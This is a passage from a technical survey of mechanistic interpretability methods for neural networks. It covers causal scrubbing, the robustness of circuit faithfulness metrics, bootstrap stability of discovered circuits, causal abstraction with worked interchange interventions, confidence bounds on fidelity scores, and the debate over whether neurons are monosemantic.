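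*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues) treats the choice of edges as one optimisation problem. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) traces circuits through individual MLP neurons, which are much finer units than heads and layers.

### Causal scrubbing

A list of edges says nothing about what each component computes. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests hypotheses that do. A hypothesis here is a small algorithm, plus a statement of which component of the network corresponds to each of its variables. If a component really represents "the first number is greater than 3", then its activation on an input starting with 5 should be interchangeable with its activation on one starting with 8. Causal scrubbing makes every such exchange that the hypothesis permits, all at once:

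1. Draw a reference input at random and start at the network's output.
2. For each component that feeds the current one and appears in the hypothesis, draw a new input at random from those that give the corresponding variable the same value as the reference input does.
3. For the components that feed the current one but don't appear in the hypothesis, draw one input with no restriction and use their activations on it.
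4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each component from step 2, with its new input as the reference, until reaching the network's input. Then compute forward to the output.
5. Average the loss over many reference inputs.

The score is the share of performance that survives:

(random loss − scrubbed loss) / (random loss − normal loss)

where the random loss comes from shuffling the correct answers among the inputs.

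The earlier network adds three digits by computing S = x + y and then S + z. Under the correct hypothesis, that S represents x + y, S may take its value from any input with the same x + y. On (1, 2, 3), it could come from (0, 3, 8), which leaves S at 3 and the output at 6. These replacements never change the output, so the score is 100%. If the hypothesis is instead that S represents x alone, S could come from (1, 7, 4), which changes S to 8 and the output to 11. With random digits and squared error as the loss, the average error is 16.5, compared with 0 for the intact network and 49.5 after shuffling, so this hypothesis fails with a score of 67%.

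An incomplete hypothesis can still get a perfect score. Suppose z is now a bit, 0 or 1, and the network has a fault that makes it output x + y + z + 1. Its absolute error is 1 on every input. A hypothesis that leaves out the component carrying z lets scrubbing replace that bit at random:

| Actual z | z from the random input | Error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
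| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The four cases are equally likely and their average loss is 1, the same as before, so the score is 100% even though z affects every output. The replacement makes some answers worse and others better by the same amount. Squared error would reveal the problem because its average rises from 1 to 1.5. Comparing outputs run by run, instead of averaging the loss, would also reveal it.

Redwood Research describes a similar failure for inhibitory parts such as the negative name movers. A hypothesis that ignores them can overstate how much the named mechanism contributes, which can hide other omissions. Redwood proposes letting an adversary add whatever detail changes the score most. This does not help when two features always occur together in the dataset, because scrubbing cannot distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other.

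On real networks, the scores were lower than the researchers had hoped. They first tested a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or not. Their hypothesis was that two heads check that the string opens correctly and has equal numbers of each parenthesis, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. Specifying where the first two heads get their information gave a score of 88%, compared with 84% for the third head and 72% for all three together. The second test concerned induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and predicting the token that followed it. This standard account recovered only 35% of performance in a two-layer model. The score rose to 86% after the team revised the account to let the head match three tokens instead of one and added further routes for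 information.

A score of 72% is hard to interpret, since a hypothesis in the adding example scored 67% while ignoring one of three equally important inputs. One of the method's authors later commented, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." In a retrospective, an author called the results negative, said they helped persuade the team to give up interpretability, and recommended judging such techniques by whether they help with practical tasks. Another commenter replied that explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up well under the same test. Since the method can give high scores when the network is simple enough, a low score seems informative about the explanation.

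### How the ablation method changes the score

The IOI circuit's published faithfulness is 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit fixed and varied the test. They list six choices an experimenter has to make:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- what replacement value to use
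- which token positions to ablate
- whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it
- whether to intervene on the circuit or its complement

None of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same six choices as another.

The original test ablated heads. Ablating edges instead raised the score, and the median was well over 100% with the token positions that Wang and colleagues had specified. This result is awkward because that version of the test best matches their hypothesis. Ablating with resampled values gave lower scores than ablating with means, and ablating at every position also lowered scores. Across combinations of these choices, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%.

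A circuit's score also depends on whether one averages over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's result by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 80%, but averaging the two percentages gives 125%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gave substantially higher scores for the same circuit. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so a good average can include prompts on which the circuit's logit difference is far larger than the model's and others on which the circuit fails.

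Some of this sensitivity arises because different ablations measure different things. Tracr compiles short programs into transformers, so the correct mechanism is known in advance. In one Tracr model, which computes the proportion of x's so far in a string, an edge carries only the positions of the tokens. Resampling the edge from another string leaves those positions unchanged, so the edge looks unnecessary, whereas setting it to zero removes them and makes the edge look essential. An earlier comparison had evaluated search algorithms that used resampling against a reference circuit based on zero ablation, so they appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues matched the reference circuit to the ablation, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly. A faithfulness score therefore needs to be reported with its ablation method.

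### Comparing circuits with random ones

A score of 87% is also hard to judge without knowing what other circuits would get. Shi and colleagues turned the criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. For equivalence, they test whether the circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often. For independence, they knock out the circuit and test whether the remaining network's performance is still statistically related to the full model's. For minimality, they add a random path to the circuit, remove an edge from that path, and record the change in performance. They count an edge of the real circuit as unnecessary if removing it does not reliably change performance more than removing such random edges does.

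| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction, in a small transformer | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing Python docstrings, in a small transformer | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI, in GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than, in GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

Failing these strict standards doesn't make the circuits arbitrary. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. But Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the greater-than circuit and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit without reducing faithfulness. Some of the removed IOI edges may be backups rather than excess.

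Passes also call for some caution, because a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they produce no evidence against it, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real difference. The equivalence test also does not account for the size of errors, so a circuit that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half would pass.

In their knockouts, Shi and colleagues found that ablating the whole model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone, a pattern Vaidyanathan and colleagues later measured in the IOI circuit. The pattern also appeared for greater-than, and it disappeared when Shi and colleagues ablated with zeros.

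### Repeating the search on resampled data

Miller and Shi and their colleagues tested previously chosen circuits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested whether an automated search would choose the same circuit if repeated. They used EAP-IG on three tasks (IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement) in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. For each task, they made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original with replacement (the bootstrap), and reran the whole search on each dataset.

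They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They also measured circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit's output differs from the model's:

| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample of the same prompts | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.790 | 0.300 |
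| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. The rows are not perfectly comparable because subject-verb agreement had no paraphrases. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index under the bootstrap is at least 0.8.

Part of the instability is in the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured edge effects exactly in GPT-2 small, an edge's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. With EAP's estimates, the variation was often larger than the average. Averaging over many prompts should remove much of this variation. With 100 independent prompts, a spread of half the mean leaves an uncertainty of 5% of the mean. The final step probably causes much of the instability, because a search has to include or exclude each edge, and a small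 change in score can move an edge across the cutoff. If so, searches could consistently select the strong edges but differ in which weak ones they include. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the Jaccard index would not show this, because it counts all edges equally.

A changing fringe is a less convincing explanation for the differences between circuits found with different search settings. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, six of the seven configurations tried produced circuits with nearly identical errors, 0.19 or 0.20, but with between 10 and 28 edges. One of these six circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.086 with the most typical circuit of the seven. This measure of faithfulness gives no basis for choosing among the six. The IOI results from the same model are weaker evidence because none of those circuits was good to begin with. They had at most 12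 edges and disagreed with the model on more than two-thirds of inputs.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses this problem with a method for guaranteeing that a discovered circuit stays the same under limited changes to the dataset. Such a guarantee would remove one source of doubt, but a search can still return the same wrong circuit every time.

### Matching outputs with a different mechanism

A high faithfulness score shows that, on the tested inputs and with the chosen ablation, the remaining parts are enough to produce outputs like the model's. The intact network may still produce those outputs in another way. This is more likely when an algorithm chooses the circuit to maximise the score, because among thousands of removable parts it can find combinations whose effects cancel when they are all ablated together. Ablating random subsets of the excluded parts would be a harder test, because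 it would usually break the cancellation.

One possible way around the problem is to train networks that are easier to take apart. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers with most of their weights set to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then pruned each model down to the part needed for a given task, and often found neurons that corresponded to natural concepts, with simple connections between them. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* replicates the main results but also presents evidence that the pruned circuits do not reflect the full model's computations.

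An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs but misdescribe how the model computes them. The clearest example is a toy model known to compute a Boolean function in several successive steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* applies cross-layer transcoders to this model. These are networks trained to stand in for a model's MLPs using units that are easier to interpret, and researchers use them to trace circuits for individual prompts. The transcoders can replace the successive steps with a sum of one-step computations that gives the same outputs, so comparing outputs on ordinary inputs can't distinguish the two. Only the original computation has an intermediate result that later steps depend on. Testing for this dependence requires changing the intermediate result and checking that the output changes as the explanation predicts.

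## Matching a network to a simpler algorithm: causal abstraction

If an explanation of a network is itself a causal model, an experimenter can use it to predict the effect of changing an intermediate result in the network, by making the matching change in the explanation and running it forward. A simpler algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when the two agree under all such matching changes.

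### Two algorithms for the same task

The usual example is hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if both pairs contain equal objects or neither does, which can be written (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). For example, (5, 5, 2, 7) gives no because only the first pair contains equal objects, and (1, 4, 6, 8) gives yes because neither pair does.

At least two algorithms solve this task:

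- The pairwise algorithm computes P = (x₁ = x₂) and Q = (x₃ = x₄), and answers yes if P = Q.
- The direct algorithm also computes P, but works out the full answer A from all four digits in a single step and outputs A. P has no effect on the output.

Both give the right answer on every input, so ordinary testing can never show which of them a network follows. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, present both algorithms, with zeros and ones as the objects, and a network small enough to run by hand. The same network also works for digits. Its first layer has four units:

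h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so h₁ + h₂ is the distance between the first two digits, d₁ = |x₁ − x₂|, and h₃ + h₄ is the distance between the other two, d₂. A second layer computes ReLU(d₁ − d₂), ReLU(d₂ − d₁), d₁ and d₂, and the output combines them:

y = ReLU(|d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂))

An output of zero means yes. If exactly one pair matches, |d₁ − d₂| equals d₁ + d₂, so 1% of that sum is left over and y is positive. In all other cases the bracket is zero or negative, and y is zero.

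### One interchange intervention by hand

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. The experimenter runs both the network and the algorithm on the base input, but sets one pair of corresponding variables to the values they take on the source input. In the network, this is activation patching with a resampled value.

Suppose we claim that h₁ and h₂ together hold P. Take (5, 5, 2, 7) as the base and (3, 8, 4, 4) as the source.

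1. On the source, h₁ is 0, h₂ is 5 and P is no.
2. On the base, d₁ is 0 and d₂ is 5, so y = 5 − 4.95 = 0.05 and the network answers no.
3. Run the base again with h₁ := 0 and h₂ := 5. Now d₁ and d₂ are both 5, the bracket is −9.9, y is 0 and the network answers yes.
4. Run the pairwise algorithm on the base with P := no. Q is also no, so it predicts yes.
5. Run the direct algorithm on the base with P := no. It still works out A from the base's four digits, so it predicts no.

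The network outputs "no" for both inputs when run normally. Its "yes" output comes from combining the first pair of one input with the second pair of the other, and only the pairwise algorithm predicts this result.

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of such trials in which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Here are four trials, each of which swaps h₁ and h₂:

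| Base | Source | Network, no swap | Network after swap | Pairwise predicts | Direct predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 2, 7 | 3, 8, 4, 4 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 5, 5, 2, 7 | 6, 6, 1, 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 1, 4, 9, 9 | 2, 2, 0, 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 1, 4, 6, 8 | 7, 2, 5, 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The pairwise algorithm has an IIA of 100% (4/4), and the direct algorithm has an IIA of 50% (2/4). If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA is the same as ordinary accuracy. Both algorithms have an ordinary accuracy of 100%.

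The 50% figure depends on the choice of trials. The direct algorithm fails exactly when P differs between base and source. Two random digits match 10% of the time, so P is the same in both inputs with probability 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82. On random digits, the direct algorithm, though wrong, would have an IIA of 82%. An IIA well above 50% is therefore weak evidence for an algorithm unless one also knows how other algorithms score on the same trials.

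### The exact definition

IIA looks only at the output, but the full definition compares every variable of the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues state it with two maps. The first, τ, translates states of the network L into states of the algorithm H, where a state is a list of the values of all the variables. The second, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Every state and intervention of the algorithm must have a counterpart in the network, and if one network intervention contains another, their translations must stand in the same relation. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

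τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

where Run gives the state that the model ends up in. Intervening on the network and then translating the result has to give the same state as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm.

Constructive abstraction is a stricter relation that assigns each variable of the algorithm a group of network variables, with no overlap between groups. For each group, a function maps the group's activations to a value of the corresponding algorithm variable, and these functions together determine both τ and ω. In the equality network, P's group is {h₁, h₂}, and P has the value yes if h₁ = h₂. Q's group is {h₃, h₄}, and the answer's group is y. The second layer belongs to no group.

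Any such grouping drops some variables (here, the second layer), merges others (h₁ and h₂ become one variable), and then merges values (every unequal pair, such as (0, 5) or (3, 0), becomes "no"). The result in this example is the pairwise algorithm.

The functions need not cover every possible activation, and in this example the equation fails if they do. Suppose an experimenter sets h₁ and h₂ both to 5, a combination no input produces. The rule "h₁ = h₂" translates this as a matching pair, but the network now has d₁ = 10 and treats the pair as different. If the second pair matches, y is 0.1 and the network answers no where the algorithm answers yes. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern, who helped introduce constructive abstraction in 2019, required each function to cover all activations. Geiger and colleagues relax this, so the equation can hold if the functions leave such cases out, but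 the abstraction then makes no prediction about them. Interchange interventions use only activations that the functions cover, because each group's activations come from a run on a real input.

Once the groups are fixed, we can construct these functions automatically by running each input through both the network and the algorithm and pairing the network's activations with the algorithm's value. This fails if two inputs give the same activations but different values. For example, h₁ and h₂ cannot encode x₁ itself, because both are zero on an input that starts with 5, 5 and on one that starts with 6, 6.

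A slightly larger handmade network with three shapes as the objects has 81 possible inputs, 6,561 base-source pairs for swapping one variable, and 531,441 combinations for swapping P and Q from separate sources. Geiger and colleagues provide code that confirms the equation for the handmade network. For a network trained on the task, we cannot tell from the weights which groups to use, so we have to search for them.

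### What a looser definition allows

In 2017, Paul Rubenstein and colleagues introduced exact transformations, which don't require each variable to have its own neurons. This matters because networks often spread variables over shared neurons. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which two units hold two bits, a and b, rotated by 20 degrees. The first unit is about 0.94a + 0.34b and the second is about −0.34a + 0.94b. Each unit mixes both bits, but rotating the axes back gives each bit its own coordinate.

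Changing a from 0 to 1 without changing b means adding 0.94 to the first unit and subtracting 0.34 from the second. An ordinary do() intervention sets a variable to a constant, but here the new activations depend on the old ones. *Causal Abstraction* extends the theory to such operations, as long as they share two properties with ordinary interventions. Changes to different variables must give the same result in either order, and a second change to a variable must override the first.

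The extra freedom also makes the pairwise and direct algorithms harder to tell apart. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that one can recode the direct algorithm's variables by defining Q as (P = A). This loses no information, since P and Q together determine A, and the result is the pairwise algorithm. Setting P to no while leaving Q alone corresponds, in the original direct algorithm, to setting P to no and replacing A's rule with "yes if x₃ and x₄ differ".

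The experiment above could distinguish the algorithms only because replacing P alone counted as a basic operation in both. The choice of basic operations is therefore part of the hypothesis. If the maps are unrestricted, the definition becomes trivial, as discussed in a later section.

### When a computational explanation is true

Philosophers have long asked what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a particular computation. An early answer was that the system's states must map onto the computation's states so that the transitions correspond. Critics replied that if any mapping is allowed, far too many systems count as carrying out the same computation. In the 1990s, David Chalmers proposed the stricter condition that the system must divide into parts whose causal relations have the same structure as the computation's transitions.

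Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that causal abstraction is the right way to make this condition precise. They start from the interventionist view of causes, on which explaining behaviour means being able to say what would have happened if things had been different. Computations support such counterfactual claims too. A programmer debugging a program asks what it would have printed if a variable had held another value, and one can intervene on a Turing machine by fixing a cell of its tape so that the machine can't rewrite it. A computation then explains a system when the counterfactual claims that are true of the computation are also true of the system, which is what the equation above requires.

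In causal abstraction, several explanations of one system can be true at different levels of detail. For example, a program that trains a network may be running gradient descent, its variant Adam, and a particular piece of Python code, all at once.

Causal abstraction starts from the premise that computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation, which some philosophers deny. A harder problem is deciding which maps to allow. Causal abstraction gives an exact condition for a true explanation once the maps are chosen, but it does not determine which to choose. The old worry about free mappings returns with any map loose enough to turn the direct algorithm into the pairwise one. Geiger, Harding and Icard think that what a system represents depends on which algorithm it implements, so lax rules for the maps would also allow too many claims about what its parts represent.

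### Patching, mediation and scrubbing in the same terms

Geiger and colleagues use the definition to compare methods that look unrelated. For example, path patching is an interchange intervention that takes its replacement value from a run that already contains an intervention.

Mediation analysis corresponds to a three-variable algorithm, input → Z → output, where Z is the component under study and the rest of the network is left out. If this algorithm is correct, the input affects the output only through Z, so the indirect effect (the noising score from the earlier section) equals the total effect. No single head or MLP in a transformer fits this chain exactly, because the residual stream lets information bypass that component.

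Circuit tests also use three variables, but the middle one is a switch between running the network normally and ablating everything outside the circuit. The algorithm predicts that the behaviour survives the ablation. No variable represents anything the circuit computes, so a circuit can pass the test even if no one has explained how it works.

Geiger and colleagues show that causal scrubbing fits the same three-variable scheme, even though it starts from a detailed hypothesis. Scrubbing uses the hypothesis only to select which inputs may supply replacement activations and never intervenes on the hypothesis itself. It therefore never compares the effect of changing the hypothesis with the effect of making the matching change in the network.

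### Hypotheses that only some of the tests accept

Because of this difference, some hypotheses pass scrubbing but fail interchange interventions. Consider the false claim that {h₁, h₂} holds all four digits, that {h₃, h₄} holds them too, and that the output is yes if both copies satisfy the task. Scrubbing may replace activations only with those from an input that has the same four digits, which is the same input. The activations therefore never change, and the hypothesis gets a perfect score. In the table's first interchange intervention, the hypothesis predicts no because neither the source's digits nor the base's satisfy the task, but the network outputs yes.

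Scrubbing is also more demanding because it can give a component that feeds two later ones a separate replacement input for each route. This can put the network into states that a single round of interchange interventions never produces, and a hypothesis that passes every interchange test may fail in those states. But scrubbing averages performance over many runs, so errors can cancel, whereas IIA checks each trial.

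An algorithm can score 100% on IIA even if it contains an invented step that never affects the output, because IIA doesn't measure whether the intermediate values match. Such an algorithm would not meet the full definition. Swapping one variable at a time can also miss a wrong algorithm. Suppose a network stores the same bit in five units and outputs 1 if at least three of them are on. A rival algorithm requires four. Changing any one unit leaves either four or five units on, or at most one, so the two always agree. Turning off two of the five leaves three on, so the network outputs 1 and the rival outputs 0. *Causal Abstraction* defines interchange interventions to allow several swaps at once, each from its own source.

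### Measuring how far an abstraction fails

Exact abstraction either holds or fails, but an explanation of a large network will usually be approximate. Geiger and colleagues turn the definition into a score by choosing a measure of similarity between the two sides of the equation, a probability distribution over interventions, and a way to summarise the results. IIA is the case where the similarity is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 otherwise, and the summary is the average.

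Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, propose another, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). It is the average distance between

Run(H, ω(i)) and τ(Run(L, i))

over randomly chosen interventions, which may set several variables at once. It differs from IIA in two main ways. It can compare intermediate variables as well as outputs, which requires an explicit map. It also overwrites network variables that the explanation leaves out, with random values. If the explanation is right that these variables don't matter, nothing should change.

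Méloux and colleagues assembled ten simulated systems with known correct explanations to test CAE against more than thirty other measures. The systems include a gas of simulated particles (explained by a gas law), a predator-prey simulation, a compiled transformer and a microprocessor. The team also deliberately broke each explanation. Measures based on matching outputs, sensitivity to inputs or information content did not reliably distinguish the correct explanations from the broken ones. Causal measures did best, and most of them needed only about 30 interventions.

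Six smaller experiments each contain one fault that is hard to see from ordinary behaviour:

| Fault in the explanation | CAE | CAE without the test of omitted variables | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a variable that scales the output | detects | misses | misses |
| Omits a backup route that acts only when two omitted variables differ | detects | misses | misses |
| Gets an intermediate value wrong, and a later step compensates | detects | detects | misses |
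| Claims the output depends on an intermediate variable that it ignores | detects | detects | detects |
| Has the wrong threshold, at a value no input produces | detects | detects | detects |
| Ignores an intermediate variable that the output depends on | detects | detects | misses |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence for testing omitted variables, and the second resembles the backup heads in the IOI circuit. Only two of the ten main systems had any omitted variables to test. The test also needs care, because the network may need a variable that has no counterpart in the algorithm. For example, random values in the second layer of the equality network would change the answer, even though the pairwise algorithm is correct. Méloux and colleagues exempt such variables in most of the benchmark systems by declaring them internal, but in a network nobody yet understands, it may be hard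 to tell variables that relay information from ones the algorithm wrongly omits.

The third row is weaker evidence against IIA than it looks. The system computes m = 2x and then m + 3, while the faulty explanation computes m = 3x and then ⅔m + 3. The two versions of m differ only in scale, so multiplying the system's m by 1.5 makes the outputs match under every intervention on m. The explanation is wrong only because the benchmark fixes the map between the two versions in advance.

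The last two IIA results are puzzling. Ordinary interchange interventions use only values that some input produces, so they should miss the wrong threshold. But they should catch the fault in the final row, which has the same form as the direct algorithm. There, the system computes m = 2x + 1 and y = 1.5m + 0.5, while the explanation gives y = 3x + 2 regardless of m. With x = 0 as the base and x = 1 as the source, swapping m makes the system output 5, but the explanation gives 2. The benchmark's version of IIA therefore probably differs from the definition used here, so the comparison is weak evidence against IIA itself.

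Rarer errors take more trials to detect. In a transformer compiled to rank the items of a list, Méloux and colleagues tested an explanation that fails only when the first item is the smallest. For a list of length n, this happens once in n trials, and detecting it with 95% reliability took about 2.5n interventions. The number of interventions needed depended on how rare the error was, not on how complicated the transformer was.

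### Statistical guarantees for a reported score

Any IIA computed from a sample is an estimate. Researchers tend to check results during an experiment, stop when the score looks good, or search for inputs on which the explanation fails, and each of these habits can bias the reported score. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives confidence bounds that remain valid under all three habits.

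The first step is to state the target: the average of a score between 0 and 1 over a specified distribution of inputs and a specified distribution of interventions. If the number of trials n is fixed in advance, a standard result (Hoeffding's inequality) says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample average is within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true one. For 1,000 trials and 95% confidence, this is about 4.3 percentage points. A researcher who checks after every trial needs bounds that hold at all sample sizes together. One way to get them is to divide the allowed error probability among the sample sizes, using 6δ/(π²n²) at size n, since these amounts add up to δ. The margin at 1,000 trials then grows to about 9.5 points.

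Asiaee also uses a tighter method based on betting. For each candidate value of the true average, an imaginary gambler bets against that value as the results come in. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting money, so the method rules out any value against which the gambler reaches that amount. This method needs far fewer trials when results vary little, such as when nearly every trial succeeds.

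A search for failures oversamples the interventions that cause failures, which would lower the average. The remedy is to weight each trial by its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the search. An intervention the search picks ten times too often counts for a tenth as much. Including a fixed share of ordinary random trials keeps any single weight from becoming very large.

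Asiaee tested the method on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, using simplified versions that keep some of the 512 units in one hidden layer. The interventions swapped each kept unit with a fixed probability. The best version with 256 units had an estimated fidelity of 0.99 when that probability was 0.1, but only 0.69 when it was 0.5. The choice of interventions affected the score much more than sampling error did. At a probability of 0.1, the betting method needed 64 trials to certify a fidelity of at least 0.90, while the Hoeffding bounds needed 1,141. Sampling aimed at likely failures was more useful for finding them but took about twice as many trials to certify the same fidelity.

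The same bounds apply to patching. On the IOI task, Asiaee restored groups of heads from the clean run and measured the share of the logit difference this recovered. Restoring the three name movers alone recovered 96%, and restoring thirteen heads recovered 97%. For the three heads, 110 trials were enough to certify a recovery of at least 90%. Because this is a denoising experiment, we can learn little from the certified score for three heads about how the model finds the repeated name.

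Asiaee states explicitly that the method certifies the estimate but cannot show that the abstraction captures the right causal structure. For example, the direct algorithm is the wrong one, but its true IIA on random digits is 82%, so with enough trials a researcher could correctly certify that it is above 80%.

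## Choosing and finding the internal variables

An interchange intervention can test a claim about which activations hold a variable. Before running one on a trained network, researchers have to decide what kind of thing could hold the variable and then search for one that does.

### Kinds of mediator

Mueller and colleagues sort the candidates by their size and by whether they line up with the network's own neurons:

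| Kind of mediator | What it assumes | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full layer, or its attention or MLP block | the variable is somewhere in the layer | there are few to test | too coarse to explain much |
| Neurons, sets of neurons, attention heads | the variable has its own units | they are part of the network and easy to list | they often respond to several concepts |
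| Directions and subspaces | the variable is a weighted sum of neurons, or several such sums | precise, and often easier to interpret | there are infinitely many, so finding one takes training |
| Non-linear encodings | the variable is some other function of the activations | can capture what directions miss | few causal studies so far |

A full layer is too large a unit to isolate one variable. Everything downstream depends on the layer's output, so replacing all of it with its value on the source input always produces the source's answer, whatever the layer encodes. Smaller units can separate variables, but there are far more of them. One MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and their 2³⁰⁷² possible sets are too many to test. Attention heads are much easier to list, but each head outputs a vector that can carry several variables at once.

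The best unit also depends on the purpose. Knowing the right layer may be enough for someone who only wants to edit a fact. Mueller and colleagues consider single directions a good starting point for exploring a model without a hypothesis. They favour larger subspaces for testing an algorithm chosen in advance, because finding one requires pairs of inputs that differ in the relevant variable. Searching for either adds trained parameters that the network does not have, so the search can pick up a concept that the network does not use.

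### Directions and sparse autoencoders

Most work on directions rests on the linear representation hypothesis. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which each concept has its own vector, and an activation is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. If "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], the representation of "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5]. Each of the two neurons carries some information about both words.

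A space with d dimensions can fit only d mutually perpendicular directions, but it can fit many more that are nearly perpendicular. A network could therefore store more concepts than it has neurons, as long as only a few concepts are active at a time and the overlaps between their directions stay small. This idea, called superposition, became the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated concepts.

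If superposition is common, the useful units are directions that the neurons hide. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted such directions from a one-layer transformer with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites each activation x as a longer list of features f and then reconstructs x from them:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f

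Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second keeps most features at zero. λ sets the balance between them, and a later section covers choosing it by description length. To interpret a feature, researchers look at the inputs that activate it most.

Training an SAE requires no hypothesis about what the network represents. But Mueller and colleagues class the method as correlational, because training doesn't test whether a feature affects the output. Intervening on the feature afterwards can test this. For example, amplifying a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made a language model repeatedly mention the bridge. An interpretable feature may also reflect structure in the text rather than anything the network learned, since SAEs can find interpretable features even in transformers with random weights.

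Some information may not lie along any direction. Mueller and colleagues cite a network that encodes features in the length of a vector, regardless of its direction. They also report that non-linear methods for erasing a concept tend to work better than purely linear ones, which suggests that the linear methods leave some information about the concept in place.

### The claim that most neurons have one main job

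*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, October 2026) argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and co-wrote some of the papers that made superposition popular. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron as separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

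Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He thinks it detects V shapes, though researchers had long treated it as an arbitrary mixture. He explains most other apparent mixtures by a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect additional, related things during training. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

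A 2023 OpenAI project, also started by Cammarata, could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, but it studied GPT-2 XL, a different model from the one behind the 90% figure. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The tools and the standard for success both changed between the two GPT-2 XL results.

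Much depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure varies with how far one looks into a neuron's weaker activations, and he advises against giving it much weight. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. A broad enough label can fit almost any set of examples after the fact. The V-shape label is better than that because it also accounts for what the neuron ignores, such as a snail's shell.

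Goodfire's technical companion paper, published in November, kept only the most active neurons on each token and set the rest to zero. In a model that sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks, keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen sub-networks raised the loss by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. Explaining one prediction by a large model may therefore require a very long list of neurons, even if every neuron has a clear label.

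Cammarata's audit also does not show which neurons work together. In Nanda's example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. A variable such as P in the previous section could be a pattern across many neurons that each have one function.

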